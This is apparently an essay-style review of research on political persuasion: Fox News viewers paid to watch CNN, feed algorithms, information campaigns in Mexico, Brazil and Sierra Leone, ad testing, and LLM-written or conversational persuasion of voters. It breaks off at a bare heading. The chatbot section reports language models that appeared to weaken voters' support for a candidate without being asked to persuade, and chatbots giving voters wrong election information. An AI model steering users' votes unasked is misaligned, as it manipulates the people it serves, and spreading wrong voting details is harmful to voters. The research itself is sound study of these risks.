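Studies of Fox News's spread show that it won votes, but not how it changed what viewers thought. Broockman and Kalla (2025) investigated this in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid a random subset $15 an hour to watch CNN, its more liberal rival, for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. They used quizzes to check that the paid viewers were watching.

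The viewers learned about the stories CNN was covering, which Fox News had often played down. Compared with the control group, they were 5 points more likely to believe that people could suffer from long Covid, 6 points more likely to say that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States, and 10 points less likely to believe that Biden's supporters were happy when police officers were shot. They were also 7 points more supportive of voting by mail.

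Most of these people were very conservative and must have known that CNN opposed their politics. Under Zaller's model, they knew enough to reject what they heard, but a month of watching CNN still changed some of their beliefs. One explanation is that a partisan channel persuades largely by leaving facts out, so viewers have no ready objection to facts they have never come across.

When the payments stopped, most participants went back to Fox News, and the effects largely faded over the next two months. The trial was also too small to detect a shift of one or two percentage points in votes. It does show that even strong partisans can learn from the other side, but the researchers had to pay them to listen, and a campaign can't pay millions of people to do that.

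### Does repeated exposure add up?

If a second message adds as much as the first, people who watch one channel for years could end up with very different opinions from everyone else. If it adds nothing, trials of single messages already capture most of the effect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tested this in an experiment with three surveys, a week apart.

In the first two surveys, participants read a Fox News article opposing marijuana legalisation, an article from the liberal channel MSNBC supporting it, or an article about grocery shopping. A single Fox News article made opinions more conservative by 0.14 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the estimate was 0.22, so the effect showed no sign of fading. The MSNBC article had no clear effect. In two later experiments on breaking up large technology companies, some effects roughly halved in a week and others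 disappeared.

The researchers found no reliable sign that two articles had a larger effect than one, but their study was too small to have much chance of detecting a difference. They assigned articles to 1,194 people in both surveys, and these people received nine different combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in each. For Fox News, the interval for the effect of two articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, so two articles could have had almost six times the effect of one or a strong effect in the opposite direction. Baum and colleagues calculate that settling the question would take an unrealistic number of participants.

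They also cite an experiment by Levendusky in which a second exposure to like-minded news polarised people further, but by less than the first. This fits the idea that a tenth leaflet has less effect than the first.

Evidence from real elections doesn't settle the question either. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the effect of Fox News was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, so it did not wear off as viewers got used to the channel. The rise in Martin and Yurukoglu's estimates from 2000 to 2008 could mean that the effects of exposure accumulate, but a larger audience or more slanted coverage could also explain it.

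### Access to the other side is not enough

Giving people an alternative source may do little if they don't want it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half the students didn't use the tools, and almost none of the students who used them spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

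The researchers then encouraged some students to visit those sites, partly with paid quizzes about articles from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, economic beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially, and the changes lasted. They passed on only a little of what they had learned to other students.

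The Fox News viewers stopped watching CNN when the payments ended, but the Chinese students kept reading. Perhaps the students had found that a source they had never tried was useful, while the Fox News viewers already had an opinion of CNN. In both trials, people changed their minds after using a source they would not have chosen themselves. People can therefore keep hearing only one side even without censorship, because they don't look for anything else.

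### Social media feeds

A social media feed can show people a one-sided selection of posts even if they haven't chosen a partisan source. Experiments on whether this changes opinions have had mixed results. For three months around the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). This changed what people saw but had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

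For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the criminal investigations into Trump. Those who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative on these measures.

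The researchers think the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they turned it off. This could also explain why the Facebook trial found no effect, since its participants had already used the algorithm for years. But on X, neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a significant effect on which party people identified with. Like other shifts in opinion on issues, this one may change few votes.

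### Chatbots as a source that voters consult

Many people now ask chatbots about politics without any campaign prompting them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a British survey in which 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to get information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes American voters who did the same before the 2026 midterms. Several used chatbots mainly for lower offices, which get little news coverage.

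One of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration in the Senate race, the answer listed several of the incumbent's positions but none for her opponent, who had published less detail on the subject. A voter who relied on that answer would have heard mostly about the incumbent, even though nobody had designed it to favour her. Whether it helped her would depend on what the voter thought of her positions.

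Some evidence suggests that chatbots can influence voters without being told to persuade them. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three language models. About 20% of the Trump supporters reported weaker support for him afterwards. The models generally chose Biden when the researchers asked them to vote, and that preference may have affected what they told the voters. However, the 20% comes from comparing people's answers before and after the conversation, and survey answers vary somewhat even without one. It also includes people whose support only weakened, most of whom would presumably still have voted for Trump.

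More reassuringly, Luettgau and colleagues found in randomised trials that researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet themselves. Chatbots might still influence votes, since a source can favour one side through its choice of true facts.

Relying on one source could also matter because that source may make errors. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, researchers working for the non-profit group Innovating for the Public Good report that 10.9% of chatbot answers to election questions contained a clear error or misleading claim. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about how and when to vote about one time in three, and ChatGPT did so one time in ten. Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have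 been inactive in the tests, but the researchers said a separate comparison with the ordinary web version gave similar results.

A chatbot has several advantages over a campaign in persuading voters. A leaflet arrives when the voter is thinking about something else, and it comes from someone who obviously wants her vote. A voter who asks a chatbot about two candidates for county commissioner wants the answer and reads it, and she may know nothing else about the candidates. She also tells the chatbot what she cares about. She doesn't hear a rival's reply unless she asks for the other side or checks elsewhere, as one voter NPR interviewed does by comparing chatbots.

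Her control over the conversation also probably limits how much it changes her mind. NPR quotes Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's experience of the world, on the risk that chatbots reinforce users' existing leanings: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." When NPR tested five chatbots with invented liberal and conservative voters, four supplied lists of candidates to match each voter's views after two or three prompts. Such lists could help people find candidates who suit them in unfamiliar races, but they wouldn't give either party an overall advantage unless the matching was skewed.

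Suppose 13% of voters consulted chatbots that all favoured the same candidate, half of those voters weren't already on that candidate's side, and the chatbots won over 5% of them, a rate within the range for Fox News viewers. The candidate would gain

$$0.13 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \approx 0.3\%$$

of the vote. That is similar to the effect of 22 extra television advertisements per person in a presidential race, and it would grow as more people used chatbots. Campaigns have noticed this too. Some are already writing online material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat, so voters who think they are consulting a neutral source may increasingly get the same competing messages that they ignore in their post.

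## Do information campaigns change votes in developing democracies?

In six coordinated trials, telling voters in developing democracies what their politicians had done made no clear difference to their votes on average. We might expect a large effect, since these voters often hear little about what their politicians do. But Facebook advertisements in Mexico and filmed debates in Sierra Leone did change votes, perhaps because they reached many people in the same place.

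Researchers had good reasons to expect large effects. In Zaller's model, a new fact changes people's opinions most when they know little else, and some electorates know very little about politics. *Debates* (Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster 2018) reports that only one voter in four in Sierra Leone could name any duty of a member of parliament, and that fewer than one in ten owned a television. Party loyalties can also be weaker. In 2018, Mexicans elected a president and hundreds of mayors from a party founded only four years earlier.

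### Brazil's published audits

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It posted the main findings online and sent them to the media. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again, comparing mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with those whose audits came out afterwards.

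Publishing an audit before the election made no significant difference on average, but the effect depended on what the auditors found. When they found two violations linked to corruption, publishing them before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and when they found three, by almost 14. Local radio seemed to amplify both good and bad news. In places with one station, publishing two violations lowered the mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean audit in a place with local radio raised it by 17. Voters apparently assumed some corruption and reacted when the audit showed more or less than they expected.

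These figures are chances of winning, which can shift a lot when only a few votes change. The mayor of Viçosa lost by 200 votes after his opponent showed the audit findings on a large screen in the town centre. As that case suggests, rival candidates helped spread the news, so the effect doesn't come purely from neutral information. Radio stations also weren't placed at random, although the results held up when Ferraz and Finan adjusted for differences in education, population and political competition.

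### Six trials with a shared design

Positive results like these are easier to publish than null ones. To avoid that problem, seven research teams in a project called Metaketa I agreed on their hypotheses, measurements and joint analysis before they saw any data, and committed to publishing whatever they found. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the pooled results. A planned trial in India on candidates' criminal records did not go ahead, which left two trials in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

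In the two months before an election, each team used leaflets, text messages or videos to give randomly chosen voters facts about their politicians. The facts covered legislators' activity in Benin, the quality of public services in Burkina Faso, and irregular spending or other misconduct by local governments in Brazil, Mexico and one of the Ugandan trials. The other Ugandan trial covered candidates' policies and experience. The teams delivered this information privately and usually compared the politician with others in the region or country.

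The researchers expected the effect to depend on what each voter already believed. In Benin, they first asked people whether their representative took part in parliamentary sessions more or less than other members did, then told some of those people the answer. They counted the answer as good news if it was better than the voter had thought or confirmed a favourable opinion, and as bad news otherwise. Voters with the same representative could therefore fall into different groups. The Mexican team had no earlier survey, so it classified the news by whether the politician had performed better than the median.

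After the elections, the teams asked people how they had voted. Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.62 percentage points, with an interval from −1.95 to 3.19. Bad news, which was expected to lower support, raised it by an estimated 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). None of the six trials individually found a significant effect of good or bad news. Dunning and colleagues repeated the pooled analysis in 18,886 ways, varying choices such as which candidates to include, and fewer than 1% of the versions produced a significant effect on votes.

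The pooled interval for good news is about six times as wide as Kalla and Broockman's interval for late campaign contact in the United States. The trials had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the information changed at least about five votes in 100. They are good evidence that giving voters basic facts doesn't transform elections, but they don't rule out a gain of 2 or 3 points.

### Why the facts changed so few votes

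Most voters didn't already know the facts. Across the trials, the correlation between what people believed about their politicians and what the researchers told them was only 0.05. Dunning and colleagues also found no sign that voters whose beliefs were furthest from the truth reacted more strongly, as they should have if voters had mostly been hearing what they already knew.

The information seems to have failed to affect votes because, on average, it didn't change what people thought of a politician's honesty or effort. In some trials, voters had trouble understanding it. Other voters may have understood it but not thought it important, just as Americans accepted a new criticism of Trump without changing their overall opinion of him. In Benin, the information worked better when researchers also explained why a legislator's activity mattered.

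Distrust doesn't explain the result well, since people who found the source credible were no more likely to change their opinion of the politician. Counterattacks by politicians don't explain it well either. There were some signs that politicians tried to undermine bad news, particularly in Mexico, but the information also failed where they didn't.

Across all six trials, the effect of information did not vary with whether voters shared the politician's ethnicity or party, or had a patronage relationship with him, though one trial did find that shared ethnicity mattered. Ethnic loyalty and patronage had seemed likely to matter, because a voter might ignore a bad report about a politician she depends on for favours or sees as a champion of her group. The pooled trials had limited power to detect even average effects, so they could easily have missed differences between groups.

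That leaves the possibility that the campaigns reached too few people in each place. The shared part of the design couldn't test this, because every team delivered its information to individuals in private. Three teams also delivered it in public, where voters could see that others had heard it. Good news then had a large and significant effect in the pooled results, but most of that effect came from one trial.

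In Mexico, the team gave leaflets to most households in the areas it targeted. The official results showed that incumbent parties gained votes, but gained less where auditors had reported worse misconduct. The trial's survey showed no significant effect. The researchers trust the official results more because the survey's method for keeping answers secret confused many people. Poor measurement may therefore explain some of the null result.

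### Saturation in Mexico

Three years after that trial, another experiment in Mexico varied how many people a campaign targeted. In the last week of the 2018 municipal campaigns, the non-profit Borde Político ran 26-second Facebook advertisements that told people what share of an infrastructure grant their municipal government had spent irregularly, according to federal audits. Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, randomly assigned municipalities to have no advertisements, or advertisements aimed at either 20% or 80% of the electorate. They also randomly chose which areas within each municipality to target, so they could check whether the effects spread to neighbouring areas.

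In the half of municipalities with the cleanest audits, where irregularities were close to zero, the incumbent party gained 6.1 points in targeted areas. Most of that came from places where the campaign had targeted 80% of voters:

| Share of the municipality targeted | Effect in targeted areas (points) | Effect in other areas (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9 (2.6 to 13.2) | 7.8 (2.3 to 13.3) |
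| 20% | 2.2 (−3.1 to 7.5) | 0.9 (−4.2 to 6.0) |

These are official vote shares, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors. The 2.2-point effect in the smaller campaigns is within the Metaketa interval for good news, so the two studies don't conflict about the effect of campaigns that reach few people.

The effects of the larger campaigns are too big to come only from people who watched the advertisements. In the municipalities with 80% saturation, about 14% of adults in targeted areas watched for at least three seconds. The incumbent party would have won about 28% of the vote anyway. If only those viewers changed their votes, the persuasion rate would be

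$$f = 100 \times \frac{0.079}{0.14} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.28} \approx 78\%$$

Even the highest estimate for Fox News was 28%. The incumbent party gained just as much in neighbouring areas where Facebook did not show the advertisements.

Enríquez and colleagues think people talked to each other about the audits, or became more willing to support a clean incumbent because they expected others to do so. Consistent with this, the effects were larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be friends with each other on Facebook. They found no sign that politicians or journalists had responded to the campaign, which could also have explained how it spread.

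There is still a fair chance that the true effects are smaller. Each of the main comparisons has only about 20 clean municipalities per group, so a few unusual ones could shift the estimates. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on the audit results, but they hadn't specified in advance how they would divide the municipalities. When they pooled clean and less clean municipalities, the effect in targeted areas was 3.1 points at high saturation and 0.9 at low, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, dividing the municipalities into quarters gave similar results to dividing them in half.

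Bad news had less effect. Incumbent parties with above-median irregularities lost 2.4 points in targeted areas, but the loss wasn't statistically significant. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that many voters had already left these parties for MORENA, the new anti-corruption party, and only loyal supporters remained.

Advertising for the whole campaign cost $17,423, or about $200 per municipality. If its effects are anywhere near as large as they appear, a cheap message can win many votes when enough people in one place receive it. Higher saturation may not always help, though. In an earlier experiment in Benin, which Enríquez and colleagues discuss, it increased the effect of civics training but not of the accompanying information about politicians. But that campaign reached only 4.5% of people even in its most saturated districts.

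### Watching debates together in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone is a harder test of persuasion in one respect, because ethnic groups there have strong ties to particular parties. In exit polls at the 2012 parliamentary election, 89% of people said they had voted for the party historically associated with their group. Bidwell and colleagues worked with Search for Common Ground, which filmed debates between candidates in 14 constituencies and showed the films to large crowds around randomly chosen polling centres in the five weeks before the vote.

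The candidate whom an expert panel judged to have debated best gained 3.5 points in the official results, with an interval from about 0.4 to 6.6. People also learned about the candidates, and the share who could name the top spending priority of one major party's candidate rose from 14% to 29%. These effects lasted until people voted, one to five weeks after the screenings, whereas the effect of Rick Perry's television advertisements in Texas disappeared within a week. Bidwell and colleagues think people remember debates longer when there is less other political news.

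The gain may not come entirely from the debates. Candidates responded to the screenings by making more visits and giving more gifts in those places, especially if they had debated well. But this increase was clearest for a small third party that had little chance of winning.

In a separate experiment, Bidwell and colleagues let people watch or listen alone on a tablet. Some got the full debate, others a radio-style report of the candidates' policies and qualifications, and others a five-minute clip of the candidates chatting about themselves. The report taught people nearly as much about politics as the debate did. Yet only the debate brought their votes closer to their own policy views, and only the debate appeared to win votes for the best performer, though that estimate was imprecise. If this is right, voters needed to see the candidates as well as learn the facts, whereas most of the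 Metaketa campaigns gave them only facts.

The tablet experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people need to hear a message together. Public screenings taught people more than private viewing, but the two had about the same effect on votes for the best performer. Some people assigned to a public screening didn't attend, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But Bidwell and colleagues didn't randomly assign communities to public or private viewing, so the two are hard to compare.

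Evidence from local broadcasting also supports this, since broadcasts give many people the same message at once. Audits had larger effects in Brazilian towns with local radio, and Enríquez and colleagues cite similar findings for radio and television in Mexico. However, broadcasters also choose what to emphasise, and listeners may trust them more than a leaflet. The Mexican Facebook experiment is therefore the best evidence here for the effect of saturation itself, because the same organisation used the same kind of advertisement at both saturation levels.

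Polarised parties can't be the whole reason campaigns change few votes. The Metaketa campaigns failed in very different party systems, even among voters with no ethnic or party tie to the politician, while debates in Sierra Leone changed votes despite strong party loyalties. Even voters who are free to change their minds seem to need a message they consider important, and in some places the message may also have to get people talking.

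### AI outside rich countries

A chatbot could help with some of the problems in the Metaketa trials, for example by explaining a confusing audit or telling a voter why attendance in parliament matters to her. It is unknown whether this would change votes in poorer countries. The registration for *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a randomised trial in Benin, notes that there is almost no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots and none from a low-income country. The researchers planned to give university students a chatbot on WhatsApp around the April 2026 presidential election and measure the students' knowledge, attitudes and political engagement.

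The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes another trial, which uses AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections. The trial aims to reduce belief in election conspiracies, so it won't show whether AI can win votes for a candidate. Researchers have tested that more directly in the United States, Canada and Poland, using chatbots that Nature Asia describes as programmed to argue for one side. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compares a chatbot to written explanations and web links in India as well as in the United States and Singapore, and retests people without help about a week later.

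If saturation matters as much as it seems to in Mexico, experiments that give a chatbot to scattered individuals could underestimate its effect in wide use, because few of each person's neighbours would have heard the same thing. Researchers could test this by offering the same chatbot to 20% of voters in some towns and 80% in others. But people who ask a chatbot different questions get different answers, so even a town full of users might have less to talk about than a town where everybody had seen the same advertisement.

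## How much does the quality of a message matter?

A good campaign advertisement is often about 50% more persuasive than an average one. A campaign can win extra votes cheaply by finding it, but the average effect is so small that even good advertisements change few minds. If the best advertisements were ten times as persuasive as the average, campaigns' poor results would be weak evidence about what a better author could achieve. Comparing advertisements therefore partly tests whether there is a limit to how persuasive a message can be. The test is only partial because these messages are fixed and can't respond to the person reading or watching them.

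### The spread between advertisements

Democratic campaigns often hire a company called Swayable to test their videos on online survey participants before they buy airtime. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 of Swayable's experiments on candidate advertisements from 2018 and 2020, which covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Swayable gave the researchers its whole archive, so campaigns couldn't hold back disappointing results.

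Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service film on a subject such as texting while driving. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Measured effects vary partly by chance, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much the true effects vary. The table gives their results in percentage points. The last column is a calculation based on their figures and assumes that true effects follow a bell curve.

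| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects (95% interval) | Expected effect of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower offices, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.0) | 4.9 |
| Lower offices, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 (0.0 to 0.9) | 2.1 |
| President, 2020 | 0.85 | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) | 1.5 |

On these estimates, most presidential advertisements in 2020 had effects between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. That is much narrower than the range of −3 to +5 points suggested by Coppock and colleagues' imprecise estimate for 2016. In an earlier thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) described campaign messages as "highly variable", with some many times more effective than others. The 2020 figures are compatible with that, since an advertisement at the top of the range is about nine times as persuasive as one at the bottom, although the difference is less than 1.5 points.

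The type of election seems to matter more than the quality of the advertisement. The average advertisement from 2018 did better than we would expect the best of 20 from the 2020 presidential race to do. Some of that gap may come from changes in Swayable's methods or from the primaries included in the 2018 data. But the average effect and the spread of effects were both smallest in the presidential race, as we would expect if quality multiplies an effect whose size depends mainly on the audience and the election.

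### Predicting which messages will work

Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as its tone, whether it tried to provoke anger, whether ordinary people spoke in it, and how specific its facts were. Almost nothing predicted success consistently. For example, advertisements with facts about a candidate improved ratings more than others did in races for lower offices, but not in the presidential race. The only feature that predicted success in both sets of 2020 elections was how "pushy" an advertisement was, and it predicted how much people liked the candidate but not how they planned to vote.

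This weakens the case for using specific facts as a general rule, even though specific messages about Joe Biden did better in Broockman and Kalla's experiments. However, some of the coding was unreliable. Assistants often disagreed about pushiness in particular, which makes a real pattern harder to find. Nobody randomised the features, so an advertisement with specific facts may have differed from the others in many other ways.

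Experience in politics doesn't seem to help people predict which messages will persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of political professionals with those of the general public. The professionals did no better than laypeople across 172 messages on 21 issues (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024), and neither group did much better than chance (Cosmos, *No-one is good at judging spin*). The professionals also didn't agree with one another (Stafford, *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*).

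A campaign that relies on its consultants' judgement will therefore tend to run a roughly average message. Past campaigns' results mostly show the effects of average messages, and a campaign that could identify its best messages would do better.

### The gain from testing

How much better depends on how many advertisements it tests and how accurate the tests are. If true effects follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the expected effect of the advertisement that scores highest among $n$ is

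$$E = \mu\left(1 + r\,m_n\,\frac{\tau}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the measured and true effects, and $m_n$ is how many standard deviations above average the best of $n$ usually is. The value of $m_n$ is 1.16 for five advertisements. Hewitt and colleagues put $\tau/\mu$ at 0.51, averaged across elections and outcomes, so a perfect test of five advertisements would find one about 59% better than average.

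Testing advertisements costs money that could have paid for airtime. Hewitt and colleagues simulated this trade-off, assuming that an untested television campaign gains one vote of margin for every $200, each new advertisement costs $15,000, and each survey respondent costs $2.50. They found that campaigns should spend about 10% to 13% of their media budget on testing. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,200 extra votes by doing so.

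We can roughly reproduce that figure. Without testing, $5 million buys 25,000 votes. Suppose the campaign instead makes 20 advertisements for $300,000 and spends another $300,000 on 120,000 respondents, or 6,000 for each advertisement. It has $4.4 million left, enough for 22,000 votes with an average advertisement. For 20 advertisements, $m_n$ is 1.87. If $r$ is 0.85, the campaign gets

$$22{,}000 \times (1 + 0.85 \times 1.87 \times 0.51) \approx 39{,}800$$

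votes, a gain of 14,800. With a ratio of 0.4, which is closer to the 2020 estimates for voting intentions, the gain would be about 11,000.

Richer campaigns benefit more from testing. In the simulation, testing increased the votes won by about 60% for a $5 million campaign and about 30% for a $1 million campaign. Hewitt and colleagues therefore think testing increases the influence of money in elections. Campaigns already get part of this gain. Swayable worked for the Democratic side in 20 of the 36 closest House races in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018.

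The simulation depends on the assumption that all the effects shrink by the same proportion between a survey and a real campaign, which nobody has tested properly. An advertisement that does best in the survey could lose a larger share of its effect than its rivals in a real campaign. Hewitt and colleagues found that policy advertisements that performed well in one test tended to perform well again six months later, but the second test was also a survey.

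An AI system could write thousands of scripts cheaply, but testing 1,000 advertisements on 6,000 respondents each would still cost $15 million. Even if the tests identified the best advertisement perfectly, it would be only about 2.7 times as persuasive as the average, because each extra advertisement is less likely to beat the best so far. The AI would help much more if it could predict which messages would work, because the campaign could then skip most of the tests.

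### Tailoring a message to its audience

Campaigns can also show different messages to different people. In 2022, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested this with videos about an immigration bill and a universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first measured the videos' effects on more than 23,000 people. They then used the results to train a statistical model that chose videos for new participants based on up to four personal characteristics.

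Choosing each viewer's video by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the video that had done best overall. Adding more characteristics brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign.

Language models can also write a new message for each person, but this has shown less benefit. In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 present arguments about immigration or schools to about 3,700 Americans. Some participants read a generic argument, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored using their answers to earlier questions. Two other versions involved conversation. Attitudes typically shifted by 2.5 to 4 points across all the versions, and the tailored message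 wasn't clearly better than the generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no significant advantage for tailored GPT-4 messages among 8,587 people.

Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, the experiment might well miss a tailored message that is a third more persuasive, because it would add only one point. Any campaign would still be interested in that gain. A 70% gain would have been large enough to detect, but it didn't appear, possibly because Tappin and colleagues' model had data on which videos had persuaded which people, while GPT-4 had to guess from a profile, and political professionals guess badly too.

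Some researchers have found a benefit from matching advertisements to people's personalities. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a consistent advantage across four studies but calls the effects "rather small". In a simulation based on the results, correcting a typical mismatch between advertisement and viewer would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. However, the simulation used ratings of how persuasive an advertisement seemed, which may differ from how much it changed anyone's opinion. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that personality-matched advertisements kept their advantage even when people saw a pop-up warning. Stafford replotted data from one study of this kind and found that the differences between advertisements were much larger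 than the difference between matched and unmatched versions.

### Messages from larger language models

If political messages mainly needed better writing, more capable language models should write more persuasive ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024, in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Participants gave their opinion on one of ten policies, most of them after reading an argument of about 200 words. The researchers compared 720 arguments written by 24 models with ten written by humans. The models ranged from 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to probably more than 300 billion.

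A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but it took a tenfold increase in size to gain about 2.9 points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two most advanced ones, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human authors.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they more often completed the task. The smallest models wrote incoherently, drifted off the subject or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasion. Length, readability, and emotional or moral language didn't predict it either. The most advanced models already had perfect scores for completing the task, so larger models couldn't score any higher. But the link between task completion and persuasion is a correlation,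 and some unmeasured quality of the writing could be responsible instead.

We can be less sure that persuasion would soon stop improving with model size. The best-fitting curve flattens out, so a model 100 times larger than one with 300 billion parameters would add only about 1.25 points. On the simpler curve that the researchers had planned to use, it would add almost 6. The flatter curve predicted the results for models left out of the calculation only slightly better, though other measures of fit favoured it more clearly.

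The choice of message may also matter more than the choice of model. After accounting for model size, the standard deviation in persuasive effect was 3.4 points between messages and 1 point between models. Using a perfect test to pick the best of five messages would add about 4 points, more than making the model ten times larger. The gain would be smaller for a campaign that used only advanced models, because some of the variation between messages probably came from small models' failures.

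AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about newer models, which differ in training as well as size. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't train any model to be persuasive, and they warn that one trained for it might exceed their estimated ceiling of roughly 12 points. Such training seems to matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites a study in which extra training let a small model match or beat a much larger one at persuasion.

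### Messages outside the tested range

An advertisement would have had to be about 12 standard deviations above average to move votes by 5 points in a survey during the 2020 presidential race. If advertisements' effects follow a bell curve that far out, no campaign could find one that strong by making more advertisements of the same kind. But we can't tell from 292 presidential advertisements whether they do, because a sample of that size provides almost no evidence about effects more than about three standard deviations from the average.

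The advertisements were also similar, since they were all videos supporting the same party's candidate. Campaigns had presumably dropped many ideas before filming, and since professionals can't tell which messages work, some of those ideas may have been good. All possible advertisements therefore probably vary more in quality than the ones campaigns made.

Turnout research is a reason to take this seriously, because researchers probably could not have predicted from the differences between conventional letters how well the later ones based on psychology would work. But no one has made a similar discovery for votes in a general election, despite far more testing than preceded the turnout breakthrough.

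The evidence so far suggests that someone who wrote better ordinary advertisements than any consultant might double their effect. In a presidential race, that would mean about one extra point in a survey and less in the actual vote. We can't infer much from this evidence about other kinds of messages, such as ones that can answer a voter's objections.

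## How far does a conversation with an AI move people?

In recent experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI moved people's opinions on policy issues by roughly 8 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, measured immediately afterwards. A similar conversation during the 2024 US presidential campaign moved people's preference between the candidates by only one or two points. That is still more than a typical advertisement moves people in a survey, but most of these effects disappear within months.

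### Conversations about candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The American conversations had three rounds of messages and took about eight minutes. Before and after the conversation, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for one candidate) to 100 (for the other). They also said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

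Nobody in these three experiments talked to a neutral chatbot. The cleanest estimates therefore compare people who heard from one side's chatbot with people who heard from the other's:

| Election | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
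| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | First round: Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3. Runoff: Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

If the two chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each accounted for half the gap between them. On that assumption, one conversation in the United States moved preferences by about 1.4 points and a candidate's vote by 1.1 to 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, one conversation moved preferences by about 5 points and first-choice votes by 3 to 5. The American effect on the vote is about twice the 0.7 points that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for a presidential advertisement in 2016. Vargiu and Nai put the American effect at 2 to 3 points, which is close to the full gap between the chatbots.

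A shift in preference needn't change a vote. In the published reviews of the manuscript *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee pointed out that someone whose preference moves from 100 to 98 hasn't conceded much. The figures for stated votes partly resolve this objection, though Lin and colleagues decided to analyse them in the American experiment only after seeing the data. Some of the American change also came from people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate. They became about 2 points more likely to say they would vote, compared with supporters who had talked to the opposing chatbot.

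### Why American preferences moved so little

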